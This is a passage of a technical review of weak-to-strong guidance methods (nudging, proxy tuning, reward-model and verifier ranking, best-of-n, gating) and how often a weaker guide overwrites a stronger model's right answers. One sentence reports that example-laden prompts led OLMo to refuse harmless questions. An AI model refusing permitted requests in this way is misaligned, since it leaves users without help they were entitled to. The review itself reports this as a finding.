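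A weaker guide can also help a great deal. On a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, the untuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 got 6.7% right and its 2-billion-parameter guide got 4.7%, but together they got 86.0%. Neither model alone had both the ability to do the task and a suitable way of setting it out. In a separate test, making the guide larger helped little, while making the large model larger helped a lot, which suggests that most of the knowledge in nudged answers comes from the large model.

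### A better prompt exposes more losses

Many of the large models' low scores come from how Fei and colleagues asked the questions. They gave the untuned models a bare instruction with no examples, and in one published case Gemma responded to a subtraction problem by listing "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on past 80. They also tried a prompt containing three example exchanges, with no guide:

| Large model | Test | Bare instruction | Three examples | Nudging, bare instruction |
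|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | ARC-Challenge | 24.2 | 90.1 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.7 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | ARC-Challenge | 78.3 | 81.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 26.6 | 63.9 | 57.4 |

Nudging seems to have tripled Gemma's knowledge of school science when compared with the bare instruction, but it did slightly worse than the three-example prompt. An operator who used that prompt with Llama 2 and switched to Nudging would lose at least 10% of the right answers on MMLU. This isn't strictly an overwrite rate, since the prompt changes too, but it is the loss the operator's users would notice.

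Nudging still scored 10 to 25 points higher on average across the eleven tasks for all three large models. The examples in the prompt worked badly on some tasks and led OLMo to refuse harmless questions. The prompt therefore competes better with nudging on knowledge tests than on reasoning puzzles, and an evaluator should use the best unguided prompt for each task before counting overwrites.

### Drafting the opening

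Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, insert a longer passage, but only once. In their method, Weak-to-Strong Decoding, a small aligned model drafts the start of the answer and a large untuned model finishes it. They insert the passage at the start because untuned models rarely begin an answer in the desired style, but are much better at continuing in that style once given an opening.

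The large model computes the probability it would have given each token in the draft. The software takes the geometric mean of these probabilities over six tokens at a time (the sixth root of their product). It cuts the draft at the first point where this mean reaches 0.8, and the large model takes over. Nudging instead uses the large model's low confidence to decide when to bring in the guide.

High confidence doesn't show that the draft is right. The average can reach 0.8 when five of the six tokens are certain and the sixth has a probability of only 0.26, and that sixth token could be the one that matters. The large model also bases each probability on the draft so far, so later sentences that follow from an early wrong assumption may still get high probabilities.

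Song and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter guide, Pilot-3B, to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. With its openings, the untuned Llama 3's share of answers on TruthfulQA that were both true and informative rose from 48.7% to 87.9%. They then checked whether this came at a cost to mathematics and programming:

| Large model | GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), alone | GSM8K, guided | HumanEval (programming), alone | HumanEval, guided |
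|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 82.2 | 82.2 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3 | 82.5 | 51.8 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 82.6 | 85.5 | 62.8 | 65.9 |

None of the six comparisons showed a net loss. The programming gains were three, two and five programs out of 164, which is weak evidence about whether guidance helps or hurts. Guidance could still have turned some right answers wrong, since Llama 3's unchanged mathematics score is consistent with its losing anywhere from none to 22% of its right answers this way.

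Song and colleagues attribute the lack of a loss to the fact that guidance leaves the large model's weights unchanged. That can't be the whole explanation, because proxy tuning also leaves the weights unchanged, yet it overwrote at least 51 of Qwen3's right answers on CoPA.

Their other results suggest a better explanation, that the guide has little influence on these tasks. On mathematics problems, the large model usually takes over early in the answer. When Pilot-3B, which scores 77.3% on GSM8K alone, drafted openings for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that scores 33.6%, the combination reached only 39.1%. Since so little of the guide's skill carried over, few of its mistakes probably would either. On open-ended requests, the large model takes over later, so the mathematics result doesn't show that the method is safe there. Song and colleagues also advise against a very weak guide, because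 a nonsensical opening would mislead the large model.

### How one word can redirect an answer

An inserted word matters most when it commits the stronger model to a way of answering. Fei and colleagues give an example in which 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a team and 26 are called back. Llama 2 alone immediately answered that 21 students didn't make the cut. With a guide, the answer began "Sure, I'd". The guide later inserted "So, let's", and the large model then worked through the steps, doing all the arithmetic itself, and reached the right answer, 17.

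The same thing can happen in the wrong direction. Fei and colleagues found that inserting single tokens worked worse than inserting whole words, partly because of "Sure". When the guide supplied that token without the comma after it, Llama 2 tended to complete it as "Surely", and the answer usually got worse. They also asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. Gemma 2 alone produced a repetitive attempt with words such as "youthful" and "yearning". With the guide, it wrote "You are a helpful assistant", a phrase copied from the instructions. Fei and colleagues blame an inserted "You", after which the large model dropped the constraint. (Gemma's own attempt also broke the rule, so this is a worse answer and not an overwrite.)

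Small risks add up over an answer. If the guide supplies 30 of 300 tokens, and each insertion has an independent 0.5% chance of ruining a correct answer, the guide will ruin about 14% of correct answers. The overwrite rate can therefore be high even if most insertions are harmless, as Fei and colleagues' examples suggest they are.

### A few early tokens do most of the steering

Shen and colleagues measured where in an answer the choice of token matters most. They had an untuned 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write solutions to mathematics problems and calculated, at each token, how unlikely its preferences were under an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The two models disagreed notably at only about 8% of tokens. The largest disagreements were most common about a twentieth of the way into the solution and fell to roughly the average level after the first fifth.

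Many of these tokens were planning words, such as "first", "let" and "but". Planning words made up 1.9% of all the tokens that a simple word list could classify as planning or calculation, but 14.1% among the 1% of tokens with the most disagreement. The small model was often unsure at the same points.

To test whether these tokens really steer the solution, Shen and colleagues let the larger model replace one token whenever disagreement spiked, then returned control to the small model. These are the average accuracies over six sets of problems:

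| Tokens replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 13.0 |
| 25%, at random positions | 26.4 |
| First 25% of the solution | 25.7 |
| 4%, where disagreement spiked | 29.1 |
| 13%, where disagreement spiked | 52.4 |

Replacing 4% of the tokens in the right places had a larger effect than replacing a quarter of them at random. Replacing the whole opening did no better than random replacement, so replacing early tokens wasn't enough on its own.

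The 152 repairs and 3 overwrites mentioned earlier come from this test, which replaced 13% of tokens on 400 problems. The small model had solved about 188 of the problems without help, so the 3 overwrites were 1.6% of those. This is a lenient measure, since a problem counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts is right.

The figure can't serve as an estimate for weak guides, because the guide here was far more capable, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. When the two models disagreed about the plan, the guide's plan was usually better. If the weaker model guides the stronger one, the same disagreements will more often replace a good plan with a bad one. A strong guide is also more likely than a weak one to repair a bad insertion later in the solution. And the small model began with more wrong answers than right ones, so guidance could correct many more answers than it could spoil. A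 closer comparison is Reitich's experiment, in which a weaker model's worked solutions overwrote 27% of a stronger model's right answers, although it supplied whole solutions rather than single words.

Even the strong guide sometimes lowered accuracy. On 50 graduate-level science questions, replacing 1% of tokens lowered average accuracy from 22.5% to 18.8%, so at least 16% of the right attempts became wrong. Replacing 5% raised accuracy to 37.1%. With so few questions, the drop could be due to chance, but half-strength proxy tuning also did worse than no guidance.

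### Can the stronger model recover?

A bad insertion does no lasting harm if the stronger model returns to its original reasoning. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether models can do this, using 15 reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took 200 mathematics problems that every model had solved eight times out of eight, and cut off each model's solution at one of five points. They then added "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of the model's reasoning about a different problem, and had the model continue.

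On average, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time. They had reliably solved every problem beforehand, so the remaining 25.1% almost directly measures the overwrite rate for this kind of insertion. In a similar test on programming problems, the models recovered only 59.1% of the time.

Stronger models didn't recover better:

| Model | Average on mathematics tests | Recovered, all positions | Recovered, insertion at the very start | Same, with the model's first paragraph kept |
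|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 95.5 |
| QwQ 32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 53.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 32.5 | 75.0 |
| AM-Thinking 32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 16.5 | 55.0 |

The model with the best mathematics scores recovered a third of the time, while one of the smallest almost always did. Results were similar when the distracting reasoning came from other models (33.9% for AM-Thinking), so the effect doesn't depend on the distraction being in the model's own style.

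Insertions at the very start did the most harm. Reasoning models usually begin by restating the problem, and letting them finish that first paragraph before the insertion helped a lot. This remedy is easy to apply, and it fits with Zhang and colleagues' finding that proxy tuning worked better when they left the first 100 tokens unguided. Weak-to-Strong Decoding instead puts the guide's words first, but its guide is answering the right question.

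Li and Goyal also gave models correct openings written by stronger models. On problems the models could already solve, they stayed right at least 98% of the time, so text from another model does little harm if it is correct. On the mathematics problems that all the tested models rarely or never solved, no model got more than 9.2% right, even though some of the openings already contained the answer. A single wrong passage can therefore lower accuracy much more than a single right one raises it. Shen and colleagues corrected far more wrong answers, probably because their guiding model kept inserting words throughout the solution.

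### Why a later study found more resilience

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, came to a more reassuring conclusion. They interrupted nine models' own correct reasoning on mathematics, science and logic problems with seven kinds of insertion, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models recovered in most cases, and larger models recovered better. Early insertions again did more harm than late ones.

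The two studies share four models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The length of the insertion probably matters more. Von Recum and colleagues usually altered a single step, while Li and Goyal added a fifth of a chain of reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues also scored more leniently. They focused on whether at least five of eight continuations were right, and a model whose accuracy on a problem had dropped from 100% to 70% would still pass that test 81% of the time.

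One of their insertions closely resembles guided decoding. A different model, which wasn't trained for long reasoning, wrote a reasoning step, and the nine models handled it well. But the model that wrote the step had 32 billion parameters, making it at least as large as any of the nine, and it wrote only one step. Nudging with a much weaker guide might insert dozens of words in one answer.

Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions could also more than triple the length of the reasoning, so an operator may notice higher costs before a drop in accuracy.

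Other work tries to train models to recover. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) argues that rewarding only correct final answers never teaches a model when to distrust the text in its context. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains models starting from the openings of failed solutions, and *Reflective Recovery* (2026) turns a model's failed attempts into examples of self-correction. Li and Goyal's experiments support this approach, since reinforcement learning raised recovery by 15 to 29 points in two small models after training on correct solutions alone had stopped helping.

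A guide could interfere with recovery even in a model trained to recover. von Recum and colleagues found that models often recover through short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", and that paraphrasing the reasoning in a way that removed them lowered accuracy. A model about to express doubt may well be unsure of its next word, which is when the guide takes over in Nudging. If the stronger model was about to write "Wait" and a guide that doesn't tend to check its reasoning writes "So", the stronger model loses that chance to undo an earlier insertion. No one has tested this, but an operator can look for it by recording how often the guide's word replaces an expression of doubt, then forking the answer at those points.

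## Ranking candidates with a weaker reward model or verifier

A guide that only ranks what the stronger model writes can't add mistakes of its own, but it can pick a wrong answer over a right one. The guide is usually a *reward model*, which scores text for quality, or a *verifier*, which estimates whether a solution is correct. It can act at three points:

- At each token, the software combines the guide's score for every possible next token with the stronger model's own.
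- At each chunk, which may be a few words or a step of reasoning, the stronger model writes several continuations and the software keeps those with the highest scores.
- At the end, the stronger model writes *n* complete answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. This is *best-of-n* selection.

Dropping a bad answer before the stronger model finishes it saves computation. But the guide has less text to judge at that point, so the software may drop an answer that would have turned out right.

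### The reward needed to overturn an answer

Many of these methods start from one formula:

guided probability of an answer ∝ stronger model's probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the software rescales the results to total 1. A smaller β gives the guide more influence, whereas in contrastive decoding a larger β did. A wrong answer overtakes a right one when its product is larger. Taking logarithms of both products and rearranging gives the condition for an overwrite:

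reward of wrong answer − reward of right answer > β × log(probability of right answer / probability of wrong answer)

Suppose the stronger model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The right answer is 8 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.08, so the wrong answer becomes equally likely if its reward is about 2.08 higher at β = 1, or 1.04 higher at β = 0.5. If its reward is 3 higher and β is 1, the chance of choosing the right answer over the wrong one falls from 89% to 28%.

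The stronger model's confidence gives limited protection because the required gap grows only with the logarithm of that confidence. Making the right answer ten times as probable relative to the wrong one raises the gap by just 2.3β.

### Scoring each token

Ordinary reward models learn to score finished answers, so their scores for half-written ones are unreliable. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) tested an older method that used these scores to choose each token, and found that it often produced gibberish as answers grew longer.

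GenARM instead trains a small language model to act as the reward model. The small model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better, to give the better answer a higher total log probability. Each token's log probability then serves as its reward. At each step, GenARM multiplies the stronger model's probability for a token by the small model's probability raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, a wrong token scores higher than the right one if the small model favours it by a larger ratio than the stronger model favours the right one. GenARM doesn't subtract an untuned model's scores, so shared errors don't cancel as they do in proxy tuning, where this protects some right answers.

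Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters from the Tulu 2 family. On 805 requests, they measured how often a judge model preferred the guided answers to those of a fixed 7-billion-parameter model. Guiding the largest model achieved more than 70% of the improvement from tuning it directly. Guidance also beat best-of-16 at every size, although the guided model wrote one answer instead of sixteen.

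These tests measured preference, so they can't show how many right answers a small reward model turns wrong. Xu and colleagues left mathematics and programming to future work. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend the method to balance several preferences at once.

### Scoring each chunk: weak-to-strong search

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, built a reward from a small model before and after tuning:

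reward = log probability under the tuned small model − log probability under the untuned small model

This is the proxy-tuning offset added up over a passage. Because the software uses it only to rank text, the models don't need to share a vocabulary, and the stronger model's logits can stay private. In one standard setting, the search works as follows:

1. The software keeps four partial answers.
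2. The stronger model extends each of them in four ways, by five tokens at a time.
3. The small models score all sixteen results, and the software keeps the best four.
4. When the answers are complete, the software returns the one with the highest reward.

A weak guide improved strong models in this way. On the same 805 requests, the tuned guide won about 10% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, but it raised the win rate of Llama 3 70B from 34.4% to 37.9% and that of GPT-3.5 from 16.0% to 20.1%. Zhou and colleagues ask whether the method also works on tasks where answers are right or wrong, but they don't test this.

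Their summarisation results show that choosing among more candidates can lower quality. A pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters guided a version of GPT-2 twelve times as large, and a separate reward model scored the summaries as a proxy for their true quality. When the search kept only one partial summary, the score rose from −0.87 with one continuation per step to 0.15 with four, then fell to −0.20 with sixteen. Keeping eight partial summaries with two continuations each also produced sixteen candidates per step, but the score reached 1.01. Keeping several candidates probably helps because a single inaccurate score is less likely to decide the result.

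### Choosing the best of n

In best-of-n selection, the stronger model's confidence affects only which answers it samples. The method then picks the answer that the weaker model scores highest, even if it is the only wrong one among sixteen.

Take a question that the stronger model answers correctly 90% of the time, and a scorer that gives the wrong answer a higher score whenever the model draws one. The right answer survives only if all *n* draws are right, so the wrong answer wins with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The last column repeats the calculation for a model that is right 99% of the time:

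| Answers drawn | Wrong answer wins (model right 90% of the time) | Wrong answer wins (model right 99% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 8 | 57% | 8% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 92% |

If the first of eight draws counts as the unguided answer, the scorer replaces 52% of the right answers in the 90% case. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the same confident scoring error will decide the result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can return only what the stronger model samples, so the danger from a rare bad answer depends on its probability and the number of draws.

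A verifier that only accepts or rejects answers does less damage. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the accuracy of best-of-n when the software picks at random among the accepted answers. As *n* grows, accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are right, so the verifier lowers accuracy on a question only if it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones, accuracy falls no lower than 85% however many answers the model draws, whereas with the scorer in the table it falls towards zero.

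A verifier with good average scores can still have such questions, because one tempting wrong answer may fool it nearly every time.

### When the score rises and accuracy falls

*Over-optimisation* means pushing a score so far that the quality it stands for gets worse. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, measured it on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. They collected 512 answers per problem from each of three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and ranked them with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. As the reward model chose from more answers, the selected answer's score kept rising, but accuracy eventually fell.

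For Qwen3.5-4B, always choosing from 256 answers often gave lower accuracy than using a single answer. Another reward model with 1.7 billion parameters ranked the answers accurately, so size alone doesn't explain the harm.

A reward model can do well in ordinary testing and still make a stronger model's answers worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's error as an average over the answers the stronger model usually gives. A large error on a one-in-a-thousand answer barely affects that average, but a search through thousands of answers will probably find it. They prove that best-of-n can get worse once *n* passes a threshold. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds the same pattern in a simplified mathematical model. More samples always help if the scorer is close enough to the truth, but if it is far enough away, the error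 falls at first and then rises as samples are added.

Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious selection method that limits how strongly a high score can favour answers the stronger model rarely gives. In their mathematics tests, accuracy fell as *n* grew with best-of-*n*, but not with their method. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also studies pessimistic selection as a remedy.

Another option is to keep best-of-*n* and choose *n* from data. Schweisthal and colleagues do this with one marked answer per problem and a pool of unmarked ones. Their rule estimates the gain at each *n* and allows selection only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero. With plenty of data, the rule should choose a harmful *n* at most about 5% of the time. For Qwen3.5-4B with the worse reward model, it chose one in 14% of trials, and in 33% when *n* could go up to 512. The rule also protects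 only average accuracy, so individual right answers can still turn wrong.

### Discarding every path to the right answer

Scoring each reasoning step adds another way to lose a right answer, because the software can discard it before the stronger model has written it. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied this with two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. They built the verifiers from the same models, so each verifier was as large as the model it guided. They trained two kinds:

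- An *outcome value model* estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer.
- A *process reward model* estimates whether each step is correct.

At each step, the writing model extended every partial solution in eight ways, and the software kept the *b* highest-scoring results. This produced *b* finished solutions, which Yu and colleagues compared with *b* solutions written independently. They varied *b* from 1 to 32 and counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was right.

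Search beat independent sampling when *b*, the number of solutions, was small and lost to it when *b* was large. On grade-school problems (GSM8K), search with the process reward model was over 20 points ahead at one solution, behind at 16 and about 5 points behind at 32. On the harder MATH problems, independent sampling overtook search with the outcome value model at only four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

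The next table gives DeepSeekMath's results on MATH by difficulty. Each number is the share of problems solved with search minus the share solved by independent sampling, in percentage points.

| Difficulty | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
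| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The columns for one solution apply to a user who receives a single answer from this kind of search, and in those columns search helped at every level. The losses at 32 solutions matter when another process, such as a program that runs tests, can pick out a correct solution if one exists. The process reward model's larger losses may be partly due to its training data, which Yu and colleagues found to be noisy.

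To find the cause, they examined failed searches in which the outcome value model chose eight of 64 partial solutions to keep at each step. They had the writing model complete each partial solution several times, and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the search had discarded every valid partial solution at some step. In the rest, the writing model had failed to produce a valid one at some step. These percentages are shares of failed searches, so they are not overwrite rates. A lucky completion can also make a flawed partial solution count as valid.

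A single bad ranking in a search can remove the right approach from all 32 solutions, whereas a mistake in one of several independent solutions doesn't affect the others. With up to 256 candidates at the first step, more problems had a valid candidate, but the verifier's success at keeping one barely improved and sometimes fell.

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of relying less on the verifier. Choosing candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, improved the success rate of the selection steps by up to 11.8 points. The other method completed each partial solution once and scored the result. It worked best without the partial solution's own score, with gains of 1.7 to 6.0 points. They didn't test how verifier size affects the losses, so a weaker verifier might do more damage than these results show.

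In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) also found that scores for unfinished work are less reliable. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model and a process reward model of the same size on 23 sets of problems. The correlation between a step's score and a correct final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on kinds of problems the reward model hadn't been trained on.

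Choosing the highest-scoring of eight finished solutions gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. Keeping several partial solutions at each step gave at most 71.9% and took more computation. Always extending the highest-scoring partial solution gave only 46.0%. Even best-of-eight passed over many right answers, since 79.8% of the problems had at least one among the eight.

### How often verifiers reject right answers

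Reitich's test of one model choosing among another's answers still gives the most direct count of overwrites from ranking. Other studies measure how often verifiers reject right answers, but a rejection alone is not an overwrite.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of right answers, and close to 100% when a strong model had written them. They rejected more right answers on harder problems. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so a verifier that made a mistake could reject a right answer. In a sample of hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongly rejected answers involved such a mistake.

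Errors by stronger models were much harder to catch. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but only 17% of those from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of its right answers. If the verifier rejects 68% of the wrong ones, 92% of the accepted answers are right. If it rejects 17%, only 82% are. So a verifier that rarely rejects right answers may still catch too few wrong ones to be worth using on a strong model.

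A larger verifier doesn't necessarily help. When the model writing the answers was strong, GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 each raised accuracy by at most 10 points.

Step-level verifiers can also flag correct steps as wrong in solutions that reach the right answer. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering problems, found that the best of three process reward models was good at ranking steps, but three quarters of the steps it flagged in such solutions were correct. Justified flags are a danger too, because software that discards any solution with a flagged step will still lose a right answer.

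### Better verifiers, voting and combinations

Better verifier training makes step-level search more accurate. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), verifiers that learned from both individual steps and final answers beat an outcome value model by 4.9% on two mathematics tests. In that comparison, the verifier (4 billion parameters) was larger than the model it guided (1.7 billion).

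Voting needs no verifier. The software draws several answers from the stronger model and returns the most common one, which protects answers that the model gives reliably. In the earlier example, where the model is right 90% of the time, a vote among nine draws is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, while the bad scorer picks a wrong answer 61% of the time. But voting can't recover a right answer that the model gives less often than some wrong one.

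Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, compared voting with several ways of using reward models. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each question:

| How the software chose | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no selection | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 |
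| Most common answer | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 |
| One top-ranked reward model | 78.2 | 49.7 | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| Average of ten top-ranked reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 |
| Weaver (weighted combination) | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 |
| At least one of the 100 was right | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |

Simply averaging ten reward models gives a poor verifier as much weight as a good one. On two of the four tests, this did worse than taking the first answer. It must have replaced at least 3.3% of the right answers on MATH500 and 3.7% on GPQA with wrong ones, although the GPQA loss is only about three questions.

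Their own method, Weaver, turns each verifier's score into a vote to accept or reject and drops the least useful verifiers. It estimates how accurate the others are from how often they agree, then weights their votes accordingly. This requires marked answers for only about 1% of the questions. Weaver can overwrite a right first answer only when at least one of the 100 answers was right and Weaver chose a wrong one. That happened on 5.2% of MATH500 questions and 8.9% of GPQA questions, so Weaver overwrote at most 6.7% of the right first answers on MATH500 and 21% on GPQA.

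The calculation assumes that the verifiers make their mistakes independently. If several share a bias toward the same wrong answer, Weaver will treat their agreement as extra evidence for it. Some of its 33 verifiers were as large as the model that wrote the answers, so the result doesn't show that a group of much weaker models would do as well.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. On GPQA, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy while ranking answers from a model 175 times its size. They trained it on 80% of the GPQA data, so it may do less well on unfamiliar questions.

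## Deciding when the guide may act

A *gate* is a rule that decides, at each step or for each answer, whether the guide may change the output. Ideally, the guide should act only where it is more likely than the stronger model to be right. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this for cascades, in which a cheaper model answers first and software passes some questions to a more expensive one. The best rule passes a question on only if the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than a fixed amount, which represents the cost of running the second model.

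Guidance usually runs both models anyway, so the computation this takes doesn't affect when the guide should act. An operator may still want the guide to be more likely right by some margin if overwriting a right answer is worse than failing to repair a wrong one. When the two models' answers differ, at most one is right, so an operator who counts an overwrite as twice as bad as a missed repair should let the guide act only where it is more than twice as likely as the stronger model to be right. For methods that blend logits, the operator should compare the stronger model's own answer with the blended one, which can be wrong even when every model in the blend is right.

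Nobody can observe these chances for a new question, so a gate has to estimate them from something it can measure.

### Why the guide's overall accuracy misleads

A guide that is right 70% of the time sounds useful. Suppose the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the two models make their mistakes independently. Out of 1,000 questions, the expected results are:

| | Guide right | Guide wrong |
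|---|---|---|
| Stronger model right | 630 | 270 |
| Stronger model wrong | 70 | 30 |

The choice between the models matters only on the 340 questions that exactly one of them gets right. The guide is right on 70 of those, or 21%. Software that always adopted the guide's answer would overwrite 270 right answers and repair 70 wrong ones.

The obvious fix is to use the guide only on questions it is good at. But on a subset where the guide is 90% accurate and the stronger model is too, each is right in half of these disagreements, so switching gains nothing. In general, the guide's odds in such a disagreement are its own odds of being right divided by the stronger model's. Questions that are easy for the guide are probably easier than average for the stronger model as well, which raises the bar further:

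| Guide's accuracy on the subset | Stronger model's accuracy on the subset | Guide right, when only one model is |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 21% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 90% | 68% |
| 90% | 97% | 22% |
| 95% | 97% | 37% |

Real models don't make their mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models.

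Zhang and colleagues drew five answers per question from their small guide and their large model on thousands of mathematics problems. The small guide was the better model, with 65% of its answers right against 43%. If the errors had been independent, the large model would have been right in 29% of the pairs in which only one answer was right, but it was right in 22%. Both models tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, so the less accurate model has fewer chances to correct the other than their average accuracies suggest. A weak guide will therefore often do worse than the 21% in the example.

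### What a gate can measure

The guide's own confidence is the simplest signal. For example, a gate can let the guide act only when its top token has a probability of at least 0.6, which removes its guesses. But this doesn't account for how likely the stronger model is to be right. Even when the guide is confident, the stronger model may be more likely to be right.

A gate can instead let the guide act only when the stronger model is uncertain, as Nudging's threshold does. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one token and rises as the probability spreads out. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a ranking model adjusts the next token only when the writing model's entropy exceeds a threshold, and the adjustment grows with the entropy.

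This protects the answers that the stronger model is surest of, but even when that model is unsure, it can still be more likely to be right than the guide. If the stronger model is right on 55% of the questions it is unsure about and the guide is right on 40% of them, letting the guide act lowers accuracy. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that one model's confidence is enough to decide which model to use if it ranks questions in the same order as the gap between the two models' chances of being right. That happens, for example, when the other model is equally reliable on every question. Using confidence alone can fail badly when the other model is a specialist, as a small tuned guide usually is. A gate based only on the stronger model's confidence would use a guide tuned for mathematics when the stronger model is unsure about a history question.

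Even a capable guide may not help when the model it guides is highly uncertain. In *Decoding with Limited Teacher Supervision Requires Understanding When to Trust the Teacher*, Ok, Ryu and Lee (2024) reversed the usual roles and had a large model help choose only the first token of a small model's answer. This tended to help when the small model's entropy was in a middle range, and to hurt when the small model was either very sure or very unsure. In one case, taking the first token from a 4-billion-parameter model lowered a 1.8-billion-parameter model's score on science questions from 50.0% to 48.4%, because the small model had to continue from a token that didn't suit it. The larger model scored 65.7% by itself.

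The size of the disagreement between the models is another possible signal. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes measuring how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer, since this can expose the first model's confident errors. But disagreement only shows that at least one model is wrong, and when the guide is 70% accurate and the stronger model is 90% accurate, the guide is usually the one that is wrong.

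*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares two copies of the same small model, one stored in lower-precision numbers. Disagreement between the copies detected wrong answers about as well as the main copy's entropy did. With either signal, a random right answer looked safer than a random wrong one 68% of the time. Disagreement rose with the main copy's uncertainty when the second copy was lightly compressed, but fell as it rose when the second copy was heavily compressed, because the disagreement then mostly reflected damage to that copy. A weak guide's disagreements may likewise reflect the guide's own flaws more than errors in the answer.

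Combining signals comes closest to the ideal rule. The software can compare the two models' confidence, which works if both are well calibrated. Otherwise, it can learn from marked examples. In one method, Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small predictor with a target of +1 where only the second model is right, −1 where only the first is right, and 0 elsewhere. If the guide is the second model, +1 marks a repair and −1 marks an overwrite. Such predictors did much better than one model's confidence when the second model was a specialist, when some of the marked answers were wrong, and when the questions differed from those used in training.

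### Confidence where the models disagree

A guide can be well calibrated overall and still be far too confident where it disagrees with the stronger model. Suppose the guide is 90% confident on each of 1,000 questions and is right on 90% of them. If the stronger model is also right on 90%, with independent errors, then only the guide is right on about 90 questions, and only the stronger model is right on about another 90. So when their answers differ, the guide is right at most half the time, despite its 90% confidence. The disagreement is evidence against the guide's answer, and its confidence score doesn't take that into account.

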